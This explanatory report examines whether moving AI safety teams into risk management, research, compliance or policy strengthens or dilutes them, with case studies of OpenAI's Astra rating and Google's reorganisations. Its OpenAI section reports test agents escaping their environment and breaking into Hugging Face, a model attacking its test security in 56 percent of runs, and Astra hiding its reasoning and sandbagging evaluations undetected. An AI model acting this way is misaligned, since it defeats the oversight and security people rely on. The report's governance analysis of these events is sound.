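# Does folding AI safety teams into enterprise risk management strengthen or dilute them?

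## What does it mean to fold a safety team into enterprise risk management?

An AI safety team at an AI developer looks for ways the company's models could cause serious harm and tries to make that harm less likely. Many developers also have ethics or "responsible AI" staff, who deal with issues such as bias, privacy and product misuse. Companies keep moving both groups around. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported that OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president in July 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a month later Google was shifting a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to its global affairs organisation, closer to the lobbyists.

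People tend to use "integration" both for moving safety staff into the part of a company that builds the models and for moving them into the part that checks the builders, though these are nearly opposite moves. Enterprise risk management (ERM), the company-wide system for identifying, rating, assigning and reporting risks of every kind, involves both parts, but the staff who run it usually belong to the part that does the checking.

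### What safety teams do

Safety work comes in at least four kinds. Researchers study how to train models that behave as intended and how to notice when they don't. This work takes months or years, and it goes better when researchers are near the people who train the models. Testers measure dangerous capabilities. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give the usual three domains of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act harmfully on their own. Testers need a model well before its public release, partly because it can cause harm before then if it is stolen or misused inside the company. Reviewers then decide whether the evidence is good enough for a release. Policy staff deal with governments and write the rules that reviewers apply.

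These jobs suit different parts of the organization. A researcher who designed a safeguard is the best person to explain it but a poor choice to certify it. Gomez and colleagues make a related comparison between audits of a model's capabilities and audits of governance, which covers who may decide what and how objections reach the top. Capability audits become outdated quickly because people keep finding new ways to prompt the model. They also need scarce specialists and directly delay releases. Governance audits stay current longer and need few technical tools. So the case for placing safety staff beside the engineers is strong for testing and much weaker for checking who has the right to decide.

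### One risk, from the tester to the board

The best-known account of ERM comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five accounting, finance and auditing associations. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) has twenty principles, several of which form a sequence: identify a risk, assess its severity, rank it, respond to it, and report on it.

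One risk at an AI developer is that someone with no training in biology uses a released model to make a dangerous pathogen. A tester identifies this risk and enters it in a risk register, a running list of what the company knows about its risks, and then someone has to rate it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), includes a matrix of likelihood against impact for this step. Suppose the company scores both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. The pathogen gets 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which gives 5. A day-long outage of the main product gets 4 and 3, which gives 12.

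The outage now ranks far above the pathogen, partly because the impact scale stops at 5. A lawsuit that costs the company a billion dollars and an epidemic that kills a million people can both score 5. A company can fix this by requiring that every top-impact risk go to the board, however unlikely it is, but someone has to think of that rule and insist on it.

Next, an owner, say the head of product, takes responsibility for the risk and decides whether to drop the feature, add safeguards, pass on part of the loss through insurance, or accept the risk. The remaining risk should fit within the company's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that the board has said it will accept. Finally, staff merge the registers from across the company into a risk profile for its leaders. Quinn and colleagues use the US government's definition of a profile as "a prioritized inventory of the most significant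 risks", rather than a complete one. If the directors see ten entries, a grave but unlikely risk that scored 5 may not be among them, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

The definition of impact also matters. COSO ties risk to the company's own strategy and business objectives, and it includes the possibility that a strategy does not fit the company's mission and values, which it puts among the biggest causes of lost value. A narrow reading that overlooks this possibility would count harm to strangers only to the extent that it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. A developer whose stated mission is safe AI could instead score a mass-casualty event as a failure of the mission itself, but that decision belongs to whoever writes the impact scale.

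Despite these weaknesses, entering a safety finding in the risk register gives it a named owner and a place in the queue for funding, which a memo expressing concern does not. COSO writes, "Every risk could be considered a request for resources."

COSO also says that ERM "is not a function or department", so strictly speaking nobody can move a team into it. In practice, folding a safety team into ERM means either moving its staff into the function that runs the risk system, usually under a chief risk officer (CRO), or leaving them where they are and adding only their findings to the common register. The scoring problem arises in both cases.

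### The three lines model

Companies that run ERM commonly divide the work using the three lines model. The business owns its risks (first line), a separate risk and compliance function sets limits and challenges the business (second line), and internal audit checks both (third line). *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI developers, where the first line would be the managers of research and product, up to the executives in charge.

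According to Schuett, the model emerged in the late 1990s or early 2000s and became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent of respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But popularity is weak evidence that the model works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Schuett also found no public sign, as of 2022, that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it.

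The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional association, published the standard version of the three lines of defense model in 2013. CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance* describes the lines as three groups: operational management, risk management and compliance functions, and internal audit. In 2020 the IIA revised the model and dropped "defense" from its name because, according to its *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020), decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves.

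More important for safety teams, the IIA's revised text treats the lines as roles and no longer as boxes on an organisation chart. First and second line roles "may be blended or separated", and one team or even one person can hold both, but the business always remains responsible for managing its risks. The IIA says second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, though it accepts a CRO reporting directly to the board, as the law requires at some financial institutions. Internal audit is fully independent from management. The board hires and fires the head of audit, who can meet the directors without managers present, and auditors do not vouch for activities they recently ran.

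This flexibility makes "we follow the three lines model" a rather weak claim. A research director who builds an AI model and also runs the challenge to it could technically comply with the 2020 text.

Six AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, now face this kind of choice under an accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These look a lot like the three lines with outside help, but it is unclear who has the second line's job of setting limits and challenging the people who build the models. Checking whether controls work is close to audit. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors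 to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies promised to form a team "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, which sounds more like a second line. The pledges are voluntary, so each company can decide the team's role for itself.

### Four places to put a safety team

- A standalone safety unit has safety or ethics as its only task, and its head does not report to a research, product, legal or policy executive. Often the head answers to the chief executive.
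- Embedded safety staff work inside a research or product team and report to its management. They belong to the first line. OpenAI's merger of safety and research is a move in this direction.
- Safety staff in a risk or compliance function belong to the second line, under a CRO or a chief compliance officer.
- Safety staff in legal, policy or public affairs report to an executive whose main concern is how the company stands with courts, governments and the press. Google's move to global affairs is an example.

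The last of these placements, in a lobbying department, does not by itself make safety staff a second line, though it can look like a gain in independence because it separates them from the people who build the models. The IIA counts support functions as part of the first line, and a lobbying department is a support function. To become a second line, safety staff need the job of monitoring and challenge, and a boss who wants them to do it.

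Moving a safety team into a risk function has different effects from moving it into research. If a company dissolves a standalone safety team and spreads its members across the research teams, they see models sooner, hear about plans informally, and can fix problems without writing to anyone. They also lose the separate boss who would have backed them in a dispute over a launch. If the company instead moves them under the chief risk officer, they keep a boss outside research and may gain a formal route to the board, but they may learn about a model only when the research team sends them the paperwork.

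Each of these expectations can fail. Schuett reports the criticism that second-line staff in banks were often too close to the people making profits and adopted their appetite for risk, and that many lacked the skill to challenge them. So a risk function can be separate from the business but not independent of it, and even an independent one can lack the necessary knowledge. Embedded staff, meanwhile, can have an ally in the research director. Still, a reader learns almost nothing from a report that a company "integrated" its safety team unless it is clear where the staff moved.

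### How to tell strengthening from dilution

A move strengthens a safety team if it makes well-founded safety objections to what the responsible managers want to do more likely to change what the company does, and dilutes the team if it makes this less likely. Outsiders can't observe that likelihood directly, but they can look for signs of it.

| Test | Sign of strengthening | Sign of dilution |
|---|---|---|
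| Access to information | Safety staff can examine the unreleased model, its training records and the raw test results | They see a summary that the product team prepares |
| Timing | They join while the design can still change | They join after the company has set the launch date |
| Reporting line | Someone with no stake in the launch sets their pay and promotion | The manager who wants the launch sets them |
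| Stop authority | The release waits until it meets a stated condition | Safety staff give advice and the release goes ahead |
| Resources | People, computing power and testing time grow with the number of models | The same team tests more models in less time |
| Protection from reprisal | Objectors keep their jobs and their projects | Objectors lose projects, or leave |
| Changed decisions | The company has delayed, narrowed or altered releases after objections | Objections are on file and the releases went out unaltered |

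US prosecutors face a similar problem when they judge whether a company's compliance department had any real influence. An early version of the Justice Department's guidance for them, *Evaluation of Corp. Compliance Programs*, contains questions that apply to AI safety almost unchanged. How often do compliance staff meet the board, and do senior managers sit in? Who decides on their pay, hiring and dismissal? Did the company ever stop or modify a deal, or look at it more closely, because of their concerns? The September 2024 revision added expectations about AI risk, data, compliance resources and whistleblower protection, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024).

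The table omits headcount and titles because both can mislead. A company can double its safety staff while tripling its releases, or promote its head of safety to vice president while including that person in fewer meetings. Even whether a team exists can be hard to establish from outside. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the team keeps its name, it would still matter who reads its findings and what happens to a launch when those findings are bad.

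Changed decisions are the best evidence in the table but the hardest to interpret. A team that never blocks a release may have no power, or it may have so much that product managers fix everything before they ask for approval. The prosecutors' question about modified deals is useful because it captures influence that falls short of a veto. Any such count will still miss some influence, since a design that an engineer quietly dropped in March leaves little trace in the records of a June launch.

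The tests can also give conflicting results, and no single score can sensibly combine them. On most days safety staff and product managers want the same thing, and then access and timing probably matter most. When they disagree and money is at stake, the reporting line, stop authority and protection from reprisal matter more. A reorganisation that improves access and timing but weakens the other three could make a company's products safer in ordinary use while making its leaders less likely to hear bad news about a big launch.

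### A finding two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer has published a rule that it will release a model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon only with stronger safeguards. It counts a score of 60 percent on a set of laboratory-planning tasks as the sign of substantial help. Its new model scored 48 percent in the routine test. Fourteen days before launch, testers try a better way of prompting the model and it scores 63 percent, with a margin of error of 8 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 55 to 71 percent. To find out, they would need outside biologists and about three weeks.

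If the testers are embedded in research, the research lead hears about the result the same afternoon and can order new safeguards overnight. The testers might also have tried the better prompting a month earlier, because they had the model on their own machines. But the lead also promised the launch date and decides on the testers' promotions. The lead looks at the margin of error, correctly finds the result inconclusive, and asks for a follow-up study after launch. Nobody has suppressed the result, but the chief executive reads only one line about "ongoing evaluation work" and has no reason to ask about it.

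A standalone unit would take the result to its own head, who can report the figure of 63 directly to the chief executive without a research manager's interpretation. If the chief executive has already agreed that the head of safety can stop a launch, the head can hold this one. Otherwise, the head has two weeks to win an argument against a research director who knows the model better and says the new prompting method is unrealistic. The unit may also have received the model late and only as a courtesy from the product team, which is likely to be less helpful in future if the unit causes trouble.

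In a risk function, the finding becomes an entry in the risk register. Suppose a risk officer scores it 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a total of 10 when multiplied, and the company sends only risks of 12 or more to the board. The finding then doesn't reach the board, at least for now. A CRO with direct access to the directors can bypass the threshold and call the chair of the risk committee that evening, which is the strongest advantage that any of the four placements offers. But the CRO has to understand the result well enough, and quickly enough, to do so. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a committee that meets quarterly meets about once per release. If a finding turns up between meetings, someone has to call an extra one.

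Legal or policy executives would instead start by asking what the company has promised in public and what it must disclose, and to whom. The published rule gives the testers more influence than they would have had in research, because a general counsel can say that a launch at 63 percent breaks a public commitment and exposes the company to a lawsuit. Few product managers will argue with a general counsel about that. If the company had never published the rule, the same office might treat the finding as a question of wording, add a careful sentence to the model's documentation, and restrict who may read the test report in case it comes up in court.

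In each of these places, the testers can still only say "maybe" on day fourteen because the study takes three weeks, so the company needs a default. If a release requires a signature from safety staff, they can withhold it until the biologists finish, and the product team has to persuade someone to overrule them. If a release goes ahead unless an executive steps in, the testers have to persuade an executive to stop it, using a result they themselves call uncertain.

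## What happened when OpenAI moved safety work into its research organisation?

OpenAI has moved safety staff closer to its researchers several times since 2024. In August 2026 it faced a real case of an awkward finding before a launch, because an unreleased model had become so good at hacking that the company's own rules called for a halt to its development.

In late 2023, three teams shared most of the safety work. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and was replacing that division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. Safety Systems handled the safe release of models, Superalignment studied how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness assessed new models for serious dangers. Less than three years later, Superalignment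 no longer exists, Safety Systems reports to a research executive, and what happened to Preparedness is disputed.

### The Superalignment team's missing chips

OpenAI set up Superalignment in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment research, so the team belonged to research from the start. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. This was ambiguous, because it could mean a fifth of that computing power for the whole period or a fifth spread thinly across it. Because OpenAI based the promise on what it had in 2023, the team's share of the total would shrink with every new data centre.

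Citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote on X that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Another Fortune article that month (2024) reported that the company then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into broader research efforts. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company meet its safety goals.

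If the reports about the chips are right, the team didn't get the 20 percent it had been publicly promised even while it still had its name and two prominent heads, so its later dissolution can't have been the cause. But the dissolution did remove a group with its own reason to keep asking for the 20 percent.

More people left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had gone, and said that those who focused on safety felt "increasingly marginalized" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). John Schulman, who led alignment work after Leike, left in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, who led Safety Systems, left in November.

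### Two advisory teams

The AGI Readiness team, led by policy researcher Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world could cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Brundage resigned in October 2024 and announced that the team would break up. Its economists moved under the company's chief economist, and its other members went to various teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, though he thought OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. He said he left partly because he wanted to publish more freely, and he did not accuse managers of ignoring the team.

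A month earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". A spokesperson told TechCrunch that this was routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. By mid-August Achiam had left too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

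It is hard to tell from public accounts whom either team reported to. Neither was responsible for testing models before release, so disbanding them probably had little direct effect on how OpenAI handled a bad test result. But OpenAI lost staff who could ask whether the company as a whole was on course, as well as whether one model was safe in one respect.

### Safety under a research vice president

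OpenAI's remaining safety teams seem to have changed reporting lines twice in 2026. In the spring, according to The Information, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and put it under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* gives a second-hand and rather sensational account of this change, but it is consistent with what happened next.

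In July WIRED obtained a memo in which Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Stan lists model alignment and tests of dangerous capabilities among Heidecke's work. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, as the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out.

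Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI made the change because "we are training models at a much faster cadence", with less time between releases. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar case in August for "deeper integration" of research, safety and development, according to CTech. This is a serious argument, because if a company finishes a new model every few weeks, a safety team that waits for the finished model will always be late. Its members can do more if they help to choose the training data and the behaviour that training rewards.

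A critic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same memo, because faster releases also put more pressure on whoever has to object to one, and that person now works for an executive responsible for research progress.

Glaese was already head of alignment and is probably better placed than most executives to understand a worrying test result, so it would be too crude to call this a takeover of safety by people who don't care about it. The conflict comes from her job, which makes her responsible to Chen for both progress on new models and a sound judgement about whether they are safe. She may sometimes be unable to deliver both.

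### Is there still a Preparedness team?

In a disputed mid-August story, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the Preparedness team's work by subject at the end of July among senior staff in existing teams. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the "research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

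The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both say that different people are responsible for different kinds of catastrophic risk. Nobody appears to have lost their job over the change. Dent (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process* that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, and OpenAI's statement did not mention a successor.

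Whether the subject leaders still make up a team remains in dispute, though the disagreement may be mostly about words. If they share a name, a budget and a weekly meeting, OpenAI can fairly say that the team exists, while someone who used to work for the team's head might just as fairly say that it doesn't. It matters more whether anyone below Jain compares the risks across subjects, and whether a cyber specialist who loses an argument with a research manager has colleagues who will take it up. OpenAI has not publicly answered either question. It named Jain as the executive in charge of this work only when the Financial Times story forced it to.

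Constantin summarised the critics' case as "no single team now holds the whole picture". They worry that separate reviews could miss dangers that combine. If a model were fairly good at both hacking and hiding what it is doing, each specialist might reasonably pass it, even though someone who looked at both results together might not. Jain can in principle look at the results together, but she also has to run the rest of safety.

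### How OpenAI came to rate Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cyber risk if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

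People outside OpenAI were asking about this threshold before the company raised it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI kept its newest released model, GPT-5.6, at High.

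The model that did reach the higher level was Astra, which OpenAI says had no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. OpenAI had run the tests over the previous few days and reached this conclusion only the night before. It had also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, a White House official confirmed to Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

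OpenAI published the firm rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

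Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the post describes only these two in any detail, so OpenAI may have chosen the stricter rating while still in some doubt.

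OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

### What OpenAI paused

Reports that OpenAI paused training are correct, but they treat several separate stoppages as one. The table lists each stoppage, based on the posts of 7 August and 1 September and a third post from 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

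| What stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July break-in | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | After the July break-in | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
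| Work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements | 7 August | Case by case; a significant amount was still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No date given | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI paused training for two weeks because of the break-in, not because of the Critical rating. On 30 July, a week before the Astra finding, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had said the break-in forced a pause in training. OpenAI announced the details only on 18 August, together with the news about Astra, so it was easy to mistake the pause for a result of the Framework.

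The Framework had some effect of its own. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as a commitment to pause a model's development at the Critical level until further safeguards were ready. On 7 August, OpenAI took the narrower step of stopping only the work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and it began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had restarted the large run and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

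So the confirmed rating did not stop anything that was still running. OpenAI can reasonably reply that it acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for certainty, as a cautious company should. But nobody has yet seen it hold back a finished model because of a confirmed Critical rating. The longest delay it described was to a run for future versions of Astra. How far that run had got is unclear, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it.

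The rule may change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting the Framework now that its models are reaching levels that were hypothetical in 2023. Some rewriting is sensible, but it could weaken the rule. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training from its policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer stopped while others continued.

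OpenAI called a second, wider halt after a model again got out of its isolated test environment and reached the internet, 17 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of an article in The Verge, dates the halt to 20 September and says it covered all training, evaluation and tool use with the top models. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a rebuilt, offline training environment and the resumption of frontier training. The new safety structure may have helped in August, but it did not make the research environment secure.

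### Who made the decision?

OpenAI has not said who made the decisions about Astra. In all three posts it writes that "we" concluded, paused and resumed, without naming a person or a committee. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters, and Altman discussed it with Time, but that doesn't show that either of them made the decision. Under the Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI has not published what the group recommended on Astra, or whether any of its members disagreed.

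The post of 18 August is more specific about a much smaller decision, whether to pause a training run or test that is already under way. When the automated monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". But the research team shares in the decision, and OpenAI does not explain what happens if the three teams disagree. The procedure also does not cover product launches.

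### Did integration help safety staff act earlier?

Some of what happened in the summer fits the company's case quite well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks and given to a limited number of its staff. They saw new kinds of failure that the usual pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A team that saw the model only at a formal review might well have approved it.

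Astra also seems to have benefited from safety work during training. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company made changes at every stage, from choosing the first training data to grading later behaviour, and models like Astra now have to pass an alignment test before its own staff may use them. In one set of tests, models were given very hard hacking tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests that testers had disguised or reworded to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

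The July merger can't explain much of these results. OpenAI attributed Astra's good behaviour to "several long-running alignment workstreams", and Astra came out less than two months after Chen's memo. Safety staff under Heidecke had also worked on training. The results are decent evidence that safety specialists should work on training, which few critics dispute, but they don't show that those specialists should report to a research executive.

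Safety staff's closeness to research had also left a large gap in monitoring. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every training and test run in which a model could use tools, but concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous. These runs took place inside the research organisation, where integration ought to help most. The gap may well predate the merger, so the merger probably did not cause it, but years of close contact between safety and research staff had not closed it.

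Funding also changed. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. This figure is not comparable with the old promise to Superalignment, which was a share of the company's total stock of chips. The new arrangement has a practical advantage, because a research team that wants to run a powerful model with tools now has to pay for the monitoring as part of the run, whereas the Superalignment team had to request its chips and could be refused. Integration perhaps made this rule easier to set up, though a separate safety team with enough authority could have imposed it too.

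### Did anyone hold the whole picture?

In Astra's case, somebody evidently did put the evidence together despite the split into subjects. *Path to Astra* covers both the risk that criminals might misuse the model and the risk that the model might attack something on its own, and it describes safeguards against each.

But hacking is an easy case for a safety organisation with one leader for each subject, because most of the evidence falls within the cyber leader's area. The safety overview from release day describes a harder case. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being noticed.

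A model that performs below its ability can distort test results in every subject. A low score on a biology test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, and the biology leader can't establish that with more biology questions. Critics expect this kind of problem to be missed because it doesn't belong to any one specialist.

OpenAI reported the finding in some detail but released the model anyway. It argued that the finding came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. That may be the right judgement, but somebody had to weigh better behaviour against worse visibility for a model that had just set a company record for dangerous capability. It is not known whether that person was a safety specialist, a research executive or Altman. The stronger form of the critics' objection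 is that the information probably reached one place, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone there had both the job of worrying about it and the power to act on it.

### Why did OpenAI slow down?

The safety teams' new position in research is only one possible explanation, and there are several others.

- The break-in was a shock. Altman called it the first security breach that he had felt "viscerally".
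- The Framework was a public promise, and it would have been embarrassing to ignore it at the first opportunity.
- Employees and executives at several AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for ways to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result.
- Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, just over a week before the announcement of 18 August, as TechSpot noted.
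- The models themselves were behaving badly. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety. Altman's explanation, as quoted by The Deep View, was that its most powerful models showed "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected.

Sanders made the threat after the two-week pause had begun and after the Astra announcement of 7 August, so it can't have caused either. The letter came out in late July, only days before Altman's remark about the pause appeared in the press, and the break-in is a much more obvious trigger for the pause. The threat and the letter may both have made it easier to keep the largest run on hold in August, when stopping had become something to be proud of. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it also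 wrote that it had paused some work immediately after the break-in, so at least that part was a reaction.

None of this shows what the old structure would have done. Heidecke's team might have raised the alarm over Astra a month earlier, or at the same time. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, but this may not favour the new structure, because no earlier OpenAI model had come this close to the Critical level or broken into another company. The change at Preparedness also came only about a week before the Astra finding, so much the same people probably ran the tests, using methods they had developed under the old structure.

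The summer's events do show that a company whose safety staff report to research can accept an expensive delay. OpenAI said that its new security work had come at "great cost" and had delayed frontier research.

It is much weaker evidence about what happens when safety staff and research executives disagree. Pachocki, OpenAI's most senior scientist, had signed the letter about slowing down, and Altman was saying in public that the company might have to pace itself. If Jain's staff asked for a pause in August, they were asking people who already wanted one, and almost any reporting line would have worked. The reporting line would matter if a subject leader rated a model Critical while Glaese or Chen thought it was only High and had a launch date to meet. No such dispute at OpenAI has become public.

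## What happened when Google, Microsoft and Meta moved theirs into compliance, policy and product?

Since 2022, Google has put ethics reviewers in a compliance office and then moved most of them to the department that fights abuse of its services. It has also sent other responsible-AI staff to the lab that builds its models. In August 2026, it told about 90 people in that lab to move to the division that does its lobbying. Microsoft and Meta broke up specialist teams and relied more on their product groups, much as OpenAI relied on research. Meta later automated most of its product reviews.

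### Google's ethics reviewers join the compliance office

Google set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's software to analyse drone footage. The team checked projects against the AI principles Google adopted in response to the protests. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024), a WIRED article, describes a group of about 30 people who covered all of Google's core services. They usually gave advice but blocked some projects outright, including image generators and voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes.

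In 2022 Google moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the global affairs division. The company said this would give it "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". Some team members feared they would spend more effort protecting Google and less preventing harm to consumers.

A compliance office has no product of its own to launch, so this was a move towards the second line. The reviewers carried out more than 500 reviews there in 2023, including one of Bard, Google's first answer to ChatGPT. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many projects changed as a result. In one documented case, the team's work led Google to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat it like a human. The change was easy to make, but Google made it to a prominent product while trying to catch up with a rival.

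The compliance office did not make ethics reviews compulsory. Every Google project had to pass a privacy review, but in January 2024 most teams could still choose whether to consult the ethics reviewers, so a product manager who expected an unwelcome answer could avoid asking. Jen Gennai, who founded and led the team, used to argue in public that early reviews saved money by preventing costly mistakes. The argument is good, but she would have had much less need to make it if her team's approval had been mandatory.

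The team also lost the ethical review of the models most important to Google's future. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council took over the review of advanced models such as Gemini. The reviewers in compliance still had authority across a wide range of products.

### Most of the reviewers move again

Gennai left the post in January 2024. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead ethics specialist, went to Salesforce the same month. According to Dave, Google then kept 10 percent of the staff in place and moved 90 percent to trust and safety, which would be roughly three and 27 people on a team of about 30.

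Nobody appears to have lost their job. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said the transfer put the reviewers at the centre of trust and safety work that was already "baked into our product reviews and plans". If so, it could have fixed the main weakness of the old arrangement, which was that reviewers waited for product managers to ask for advice. An ethics specialist who helps to plan every product will hear about a bad idea sooner.

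However, some staff said nobody had told them how reviews under the AI principles would now work, and Gabriel declined to explain. So it is unclear whether the 27 people kept the power to block a project or only gained more chances to comment on one.

Trust and safety was also part of global affairs, so the reviewers stayed in the same division. If they lost influence, it was probably because of changes within it. They had lost the founder who helped write the principles and were no longer a single group with one job.

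### Other staff move closer to the models

In April 2024 Google moved a different group the other way, announcing in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in its Research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google said it had recently moved other responsibility teams to trust and safety, where it was investing more in testing.

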